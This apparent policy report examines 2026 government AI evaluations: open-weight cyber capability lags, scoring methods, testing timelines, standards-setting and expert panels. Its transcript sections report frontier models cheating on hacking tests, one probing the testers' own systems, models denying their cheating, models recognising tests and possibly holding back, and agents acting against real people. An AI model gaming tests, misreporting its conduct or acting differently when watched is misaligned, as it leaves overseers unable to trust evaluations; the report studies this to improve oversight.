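Three 2026 evaluations examined how long it takes for abilities like those of the best closed models to appear in models that anyone can download. This delay matters to governments because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can use those abilities without the developer's safeguards.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight models and closed ones at four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten attempts at The Last Ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to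 ten months for most of 2025, so the time to prepare before open-weight models catch up seems to be shrinking.

AISI admits that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tailor its methods to them. Cost may matter more, since a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. Extra attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but if it fails partly through bad luck, comparing models at equal token limits understates the danger of the cheaper one.

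CAISI's May report estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The model was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, and DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

The difference from DeepSeek's figure comes mainly from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them use questions that were not public. On one of these, which involves translating programs into other programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of science questions, the scores were 90 and 96. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on those science questions, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the gap.

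CAISI combined the nine results with a method from school testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

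CAISI's single ability score is convenient, but it gives mathematics as much weight as hacking. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking result from only some of the tasks in that benchmark. A minister worried about cyber-attacks would learn more from AISI's five-month figure, while one interested in competition with China might prefer CAISI's eight-month figure.

The two offices tested Kimi K3 together after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. With so few tasks, Kimi K3's score has a rough margin of error of up to 14 points either way, so ExploitBench alone can't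 establish that it is better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is much clearer. On average, the American models managed the most serious kind of attack, running code of their own choosing on the target, in 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 managed it in none. But a model that fails all of *n* tasks could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 7 per cent here.

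The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. That makes it a fair test of ability, but ordinary users of those models would still have those safeguards in place. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The intervals below, calculated with an exact method for small samples, are wide because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

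| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Two equally capable models could easily score three and six out of ten by luck. The later Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that the first version had failed to complete, which is other evidence that it was better. Average progress is more informative than the number of complete attacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, a large difference.

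### Reading the transcripts

A model can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. To find out how it got its score, testers read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on cheating in the transcripts of its hacking tests. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside the task's limits to take a shortcut. It used another language model to search for cheating, and checked that monitor against examples people had found by hand.

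The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with 475 runs each. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the task and probed the testing software for answers. The true rates are probably higher, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests to AISI that the details of a model's training matter a lot.

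These figures count attempts to cheat, and an attempt that fails or gets caught doesn't inflate a published score. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected those results. CAISI's Hamin and Edelman searched their office's old transcripts for successful cheating and found it in at least 0.3 per cent of runs on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and at least 4.8 per cent of runs on one of CAISI's internal tests. On the internal test, models had crashed the target server with a crude attack instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find. An error of nearly five points could change which of two similar models scores higher.

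Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models in AISI's study didn't consistently admit to it, and less than half the time they described what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In a few cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Sometimes the testers' own mistakes make cheating more likely. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

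Clearer rules and fewer loopholes would prevent some cheating. Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the answer, but it also makes the test less realistic, because real attackers look things up all the time. Testers have to decide whether they want to know if a model can find a new way into a system or if it can get in by any means, including copying a published solution.

### When a model recognises a test

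Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Two of the researchers work at AISI. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

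Li and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests when asked. Models may not do this unprompted in the middle of a task, but there is some evidence that they do. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude.

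Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being in a test. The models' behaviour on safety questions changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found little effect when reasoning models say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment, a judgment of whether a model behaves as intended, because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

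A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some types of test more than others. If a model completes The Last Ones without cheating, it has the ability whether or not it knew it was in a test. A low score is more doubtful, because the model may have held back on purpose. Behavioural tests are the most vulnerable, because a model that behaves well when it thinks someone is watching may not do so with real users, and one that misbehaves may have assumed that nothing in a simulation matters.

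More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April, AISI reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the testers' precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of the people running it.

### When testers run out of time

In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three levels of testing. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, testers spent another week or two on tailored elicitation and new ways of attacking the safeguards. The most thorough level, with full teams of outside specialists and sometimes studies of human participants, could take several more weeks.

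The first two levels, run one after another, could take nearly all of the 30 days that the American order allows. An office that found something alarming in the third week would then have to rush its investigation or finish it late. Deadlines also make it harder to check for cheating, because someone has to read the transcripts. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

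When an office gets early access to a model, the developer may keep improving it during testing. Mythos Preview's best results came from a version that AISI received after its first tests. An office that tests only an early version may describe a weaker model than the one the company releases.

### From a score to real harm

Attacking the simulated network in The Last Ones is easier than attacking a well-run company. Nobody defends the network, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a way through. AISI therefore concluded from its first tests of Mythos Preview only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences, and is building simulations with active defenders to find out.

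Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview accused Anthropic of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiles the public evidence. It reports that some also pointed to GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Benchmarks may cover only part of an attacker's work. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a known flaw and measures whether it can build an attack on it, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw itself.

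In biology, a test score is even weaker evidence that a model could cause real harm. The best models now do far better than AISI's experts on its biology questions, but answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. AISI also tests whether models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, which is closer to what an attacker would need. Even a perfect score on those tests wouldn't show that a beginner could get the materials, follow the advice and avoid being caught.

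### Reporting the result

The developer needs technical details, including the prompts, tools and model version the office used. It may then publish part of the findings itself. The GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of that model, has separate sections for the results of CAISI's and AISI's hacking tests.

Ministers need far less technical detail but should still know the test conditions. AISI's full statement of a time horizon is a good example. It gives the token limit, the success rate and the length of the tasks, and restricts the claim to tasks similar to those in AISI's collection. A minister who reads only that "Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes" could think the model can't do any longer task.

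A useful briefing on Mythos Preview's first test might say that the model took over a small, undefended network in three of ten attempts, that nobody knows how it would do against good defences, and that more computing power would probably improve its results. The minister could then ask how many British organisations are as badly defended as the simulated one. AISI can't answer that with a model test, but the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations and works with AISI, may be able to.

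### What deeper access would solve

Testing a model without its safeguards avoids most of the problem of refusals. Seeing its full written reasoning makes cheating easier to study, although AISI's results suggest it won't reveal every case. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of its analysis because it couldn't see all of their reasoning. Earlier access would give testers time for slower work, but they would also need to check the final version.

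Access to a model's internal workings could help an office test a model that recognises when it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. They knew what to look for because they had created the behaviour themselves, but an office testing a company's new model would not have that knowledge.

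AISI's hacking results are limited most by a lack of long tasks, people to time on them and realistic defenders to test against. No developer can supply these, and AISI would need them just as much if it had every frontier model's weights. Deeper access could even add to the shortage, because better elicitation raises scores and the existing tasks then become too easy sooner. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models already succeed so often on the short tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

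## How do testing practices become standards?

AISI's finding that a higher token limit raises hacking scores began as one team's result. Before a developer in California or a regulator in Brussels can rely on it, other testers have to adopt the method, someone has to document it, and a wider group has to agree to it. A law may then attach consequences to following it. Different people run each stage, and the later stages take far longer.

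| Stage | Who decides | How long a recent case took | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | The office that publishes it, and each tester who chooses to use it | Three months for one evaluator to try it and switch | None |
| Published guidance | The office or group of offices that writes it | Seven months for the international network's first document | Voluntary |
| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it, the Commission endorses it and companies choose whether to sign | Under a year for the EU's general-purpose code | Voluntary, but a company can use it to show compliance |
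| Formal standard | Recognised standards bodies | About three years for a European standard on quality management | Voluntary |
| Legal effect | The European Commission, after reviewing the standard | The review starts only once the standard is published | Authorities presume that a company following the standard complies |

### Software spreads by adoption

AISI released Inspect in May 2024 as free software for building tests, scoring them and recording detailed logs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR built its cloud testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. More than 240 people have contributed to the main package, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests.

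Inspect became popular without a formal vote. Testers adopted it because it saved them work immediately, which is a stronger incentive than a recommendation. Results also become easier to compare when teams keep the same kinds of log. But two teams using Inspect can set token limits that differ by a factor of twenty, so using the same software doesn't guarantee that they test in the same way. Inspect's popularity also doesn't show that the tests people build with it are good.

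In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which describes five layers of testing infrastructure. "Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "Isolate" covers how to contain a model according to the risk of the work. "Connect" manages and records calls to the companies that supply models, "Run" provides researchers with machines and data, and "Scale" gives them enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models. Researchers can adopt a single layer, and a government starting from nothing can copy all five, which AISI calls "building their own AISI".

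AISI describes the June playbook as a snapshot. That summer, AI agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October, AISI had changed the security of its test environment and was describing the work that remained, so a formal standard based on the playbook might already have needed an amendment.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

American guidance on testing appears in NIST's AI 800 series. AI 800-1 covers how developers can manage the risk of deliberate misuse of their models. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists it as a second public draft, open for comment until March 2025. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests, in which software scores a model's answers. CAISI took comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

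For AI 800-3, the statistical document, NIST analysed the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. It used a method that estimates how hard each question is as well as how well each model does. In many cases this measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than the usual techniques.

Anyone can comment on NIST's draft guidance. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a group of civil rights organisations, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asked NIST to expand it. NIST decides how to use such comments, and companies then choose whether to follow the final guidance.

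Voluntary guidance has more influence when it fits into something companies already use. In their October guide to incidents in training and testing, NIST, NSA and CISA tied many recommendations to specific controls in NIST's older Cybersecurity Framework. The advice to give an agent only the access its task requires, for example, refers to an existing control on access permissions. A company that organises its security around the framework can add the new advice to its existing checks.

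NIST also tests models itself. In July 2026 it launched a programme called AITE that scores models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. If developers start quoting their AITE scores, the test could become a standard in practice even if no committee adopts it.

Britain has chosen a similar approach. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. Three weeks later, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), set out the practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent. AISI is particularly concerned that risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. It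 wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Recommending what works is a sensible role for AISI, which has no legal powers but has seen several companies' models and safeguards. However, a developer can ignore a recommended practice it finds expensive.

### What the international network agreed

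According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Several of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024. Its members tested models together before they wrote guidance. After multilingual and cybersecurity tests in February 2025, they jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity threats, an exercise AISI described that July.

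CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and they completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes its advice under four headings: choosing what to test, making results comparable, bringing out a model's ability, and running the test and recording what happened.

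The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that, for results to be comparable, evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way. But they may need to prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

The advice on elicitation is more specific. Evaluators should divide a test's questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for refining prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. The method follows a protocol that AISI published in July 2025, about a year before it appeared in guidance from ten members.

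This split prevents evaluators from tuning their methods to the questions they will report on, but it leaves fewer questions to report on. On a test with 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 3, tune on 72 and report on 25. If a model answers half of those 25 correctly, its score has a standard error of 10 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 100. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each set matters more. For a small test, an evaluator would do better to tune on questions from outside the test.

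The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs, including the model version and all settings. They should check their first results against the developer's scores, because a company that hosts a model may run a weaker version without the evaluator noticing.

The document covers only part of AISI's and CAISI's work. It leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and behaviour, uplift studies, advice on building new tests, and the interpretation of results. The members seem to have started where agreement was easiest. A model that answers multiple-choice questions is much simpler to test than one that spends hours attacking The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, although the attack result probably matters more to a minister. The members plan to work on agents next.

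Some members published separate advice on questions the network hasn't settled. France's institute recommends deciding first what decision a test will inform, then starting with tests that need few resources and running more thorough ones only if those find something. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing complete products, because those are what people use. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had already recommended testing systems as well as models. But in February 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that evaluators agreed they should test systems but still had not agreed how.

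Members of the network can also use international guidance to spread their own methods. The network built its document on AI 800-2 in particular, and in July it was still linking to NIST's first draft. In February, CAISI had pointed out that the network's emerging consensus reflected CAISI's own work, and promised to keep advocating for US interests. Australia published the guidance on 24 July, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that it is for evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. An American draft therefore influenced official advice in Australia less than four months after its comment period closed. Smaller offices save a lot of work this way, but they also inherit any mistake in the draft.

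### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to law than any of this guidance. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. It turns the broad duties in Article 55 of the AI Act into more specific commitments, including some use of independent external evaluators.

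Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter covers testing. It requires model evaluations to be reproducible, internally valid (the result reflects what happened in the test, not a flaw in how the testers ran it) and externally valid (the result is informative about the world outside the test). The network's guidance refers to these requirements, so evaluators who follow it should find it easier to meet the code.

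Commitment 8 covers who inside a developer is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the developer must assign: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

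That report, published more than a year after the code, uses the methods lawyers apply to legislation to work out what a voluntary document means. It ends with practical recommendations and a detailed checklist. So the code needed its own guidance, because "appropriate resources" could mean very different things to a company and a regulator.

Companies that sign the code can discuss how to apply it in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. This helps them agree on details as technology changes, and the office can learn early if a commitment doesn't work. But the office also supervises these companies. If they all say a test is too expensive, the office needs its own evidence to judge whether they are right.

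### How a harmonised standard differs

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, whose experts draft the text. The draft then goes through a comment period, called an enquiry, and a formal vote, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. For the AI Act, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21 drafts the standards, and experts join it through their national standards bodies.

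Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, gives it legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies following the standard are then presumed to comply unless authorities prove otherwise. The Commission made a stronger claim in a reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, describing such companies as "automatically deemed compliant", but the FAQ is more precise because the presumption can be wrong.

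Article 55 of the EU AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. The code doesn't create this presumption, so a developer following the standard would have a stronger defence if the AI Office criticised its testing.

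No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models is on the way. *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, on ai-act-law.eu, covers both these models and high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. But all ten subjects in the Commission's published list of requests concern high-risk systems, and the FAQ gives no due date for a standard on general-purpose models.

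The high-risk standards show how long a standard might take. Some accounts date the Commission's request to 2021, the year JTC 21 began. The formal decision's number, C(2023)3215 in the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, dates it to 2023, before the Act became law. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

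In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard on managing AI. Its goals and definitions didn't match the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new one.

Late standards have already delayed part of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission acknowledged that missing standards were making the Act harder to apply, and proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The EU has since moved the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. It did not delay the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice served in place of the missing standards.

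### One practice from start to finish

One simple practice is to state, with every published score, how much computing the model could use. The evidence for this practice came from the study of token limits that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026.

Inspect helps because it keeps detailed logs, which a tester can publish or share with a developer. AISI has also released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where the result is still uncertain and stops where it is precise enough. Testers who use it use less computing, but their readers need to know how much each task received.

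The practice reached international guidance within four months. The network's document tells evaluators to report "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before answering, and refers them to AISI's work on token limits. The network considers those limits more relevant to agents, though, so fuller guidance may have to wait for its next document. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust a result. The Canadian institute makes exceptions for dangerous details such as weapons data, but a token limit would not help anyone build a weapon, so there is little reason to keep it secret.

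The EU's code gives some legal weight to disclosing a test's token limit and setting it high enough. Another team can't reproduce a hacking score without knowing the limit, so a developer that hides it will struggle to show that its evaluation is reproducible. The code also requires developers to give their risk staff enough computing power, which makes a very low limit harder to excuse.

The next stage is a formal standard. If the Commission requested one in January 2027, and CEN and CENELEC took as long as they did over quality management, they would adopt it in about 2030. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and at that pace adoption would come in 2033. The Commission proposed in October to cut the average to four years. After adoption, the Commission would have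 to review the standard and cite it before developers could benefit from the presumption.

### Too early or too late?

People who want to wait before setting standards point out that the methods are still changing. If a European standard had fixed the token limit at the 2.5 million that AISI keeps for its long-term trend, the required test would now greatly understate what the best models can do. A developer could run that test, report that its model was fairly weak, and be presumed to comply with the law. The AI Office would then have to prove that a test the EU had approved wasn't good enough.

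Waiting leaves more of the decision to developers. Article 55 of the EU AI Act calls for state-of-the-art testing, but someone has to define that. The gap is wider in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. The first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds are undefined. AISI can report, for example, that a model breaks into a network in three out of ten attempts, but nobody has decided what rate is acceptable. The MPs also found no independent verification of companies' safety claims.

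OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a middle course of establishing agreed safeguards, learning from experience and strengthening the rules as models improve. This is reasonable, but it also suits a large developer, because companies are likely to agree on safeguards they already have. Its success depends on how quickly anyone can change the rules. The network can update its guidance in months, but a weak harmonised standard could stay in force for years while CEN and CENELEC work on its replacement.

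Part of the disagreement disappears if a standard covers how to report a test before how to run one. A rule that developers must state the token limit, number of attempts, tools and whether safeguards were on would have made sense in 2024 and will probably still make sense in 2030. A standard could also ask for scores at several token limits, as AISI recommends. Specific limits, tasks and methods of attack belong in guidance that an office can change quickly. The Commission's October proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications, which might let a standard refer to such guidance.

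Under a reporting rule, a developer could still run a poor test and describe it honestly, but the AI Office could see that the test was poor and ask for a better one. It would have difficulty judging the test from a score alone.

Better science alone won't settle where to set risk thresholds. The British MPs want the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. A committee of engineers can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, but it has no particular authority to decide how much of that ability the public should tolerate.

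### Who sits on the committee

Writing a standard takes years of meetings. Large AI companies can easily pay employees to attend, but university researchers and small charities usually can't afford to. Critics therefore worry that companies will write the standards that later protect them in law. Outsiders also find it hard to see who argued for what. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

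The usual argument for including companies is that they know how the technology works, and a committee without them could write requirements that nobody can meet. JTC 21 also includes experts from universities and civil society, and the Commission helps fund wider participation. StandICT, an EU-backed programme, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts working on standards for digital technology. That averages less than €8,000 each, only enough for travel and some weeks of work.

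The Commission's final review offers more protection, because the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't do what the Act requires. For a standard on testing frontier models, the reviewers would need to be able to recognize a weak test. The AI Office is the obvious part of the Commission to provide that knowledge, which is a good reason for it to run some tests itself, even when a developer has already run them. If a standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can also adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications".

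In the United States, companies may help to write the rules more directly. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. A European committee with national delegations, a public enquiry and a final review has its faults, but it looks fairly open by comparison.

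Speeding up standards can also narrow the group that writes them. The Commission's October proposal aims to make the process faster and give smaller companies a larger role, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A year earlier, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to hand six of its most delayed AI drafts to a small group of experts who were already active, in an attempt to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Those experts could start at once because they knew the drafts, but people who had lacked the money or time to take part before now had even less chance to help write them.

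## How does an office draw on scientists outside government?

Testing one frontier model thoroughly may require a virologist, a network security specialist and someone who studies manipulation, and few offices can keep all of them on staff. Government AI offices bring in outside scientists in four ways.

| Channel | Main example | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The EU's scientific panel | Judging new risks and whether a testing method is sound |
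| Appointed experts | Scientists who evaluate a model for the European Commission | Rare skills for a single investigation |
| Contracts | The EU AI Office's tender for technical assistance | Tests built to the office's own specification |
| Grants | AISI's Alignment Project | Open research questions, with results that others can use |

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60. Members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity.

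Most of the panel's members work in universities, according to the European Commission, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge. Other members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, so at least some members test frontier models professionally.

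Nationality also affected the selection. Member states had to approve the panel's rules and used that power to insist on quotas, according to *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Each EU country gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job.

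The Commission found at least one member from each of the 27 EU countries. Its list has 49 people from the EU, Iceland and Norway, one more than the minimum of 48. It filled 11 of the 12 places open to people from elsewhere, which suggests that it might have chosen more of them without the quota.

One of the panel's tasks is to help develop methods for evaluating models, including benchmarks, but that work has barely begun. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, when members discussed priorities for work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

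The panel has been quicker to help with enforcement. After a special meeting on 9 October, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents. This is a good use of part-time advisers, because a specialist can tell an official in an afternoon which records a company should have.

### Qualified alerts

The panel can also issue a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model either "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.

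The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in that category, if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A very capable model trained with fewer calculations could escape the extra duties until somebody noticed what it could do. An alert can lead the Commission to designate such a model as having systemic risk.

An alert has to state the facts and the reasons for concern, and a majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide what to do. It can close the alert, or inform the AI Board and use its own enforcement powers. If it acts, a rapporteur (a lead member) and two other panel members advise the Commission.

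Members may struggle to gather evidence for an alert. A rapporteur who wants a company's documents needs the support of a third of the panel (20 members), and the AI Office can still refuse. If the office agrees, only the rapporteur and two contributors can see what the company sends. At least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert based on those documents would therefore come from people who hadn't read them.

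The European Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so any alert they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid. This is a poor incentive, because the most useful alert would concern a danger the office hadn't thought to ask about.

The Commission has not announced any qualified alert, and its account of the panel's work up to late November 2026 mentions none. The panel could still have issued one without the public knowing, because its transparency rules require it to publish "opinions or recommendations", with exceptions for confidential material, and don't mention alerts by name.

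Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

### Experts who test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92 of the AI Act. Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how it chooses them.

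Under Article 3, the European Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider (the Act's term for a company that offers an AI model or system). It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. These include contracts with "any other provider", so the Commission would have to consider an expert's contract with Google in an evaluation of an OpenAI model.

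These ties don't automatically exclude anyone, because the Commission only has to "take into account" what it finds. It must also consider whether an expert has evaluated models for it before, but the regulation doesn't specify whether that counts for or against the expert.

Each expert must submit a declaration of interest, which covers relevant circumstances of close family members, and stay independent until the appointment ends. The Commission must also check that the expert has or can use proper information security. An evaluation may involve a model's weights, which would be much easier to steal from an ordinary university server than from the developer.

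A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high bar makes it hard for a company to remove a tough tester by raising vague doubts. The Commission can also end an appointment if the expert's security measures lapse, or if their circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence.

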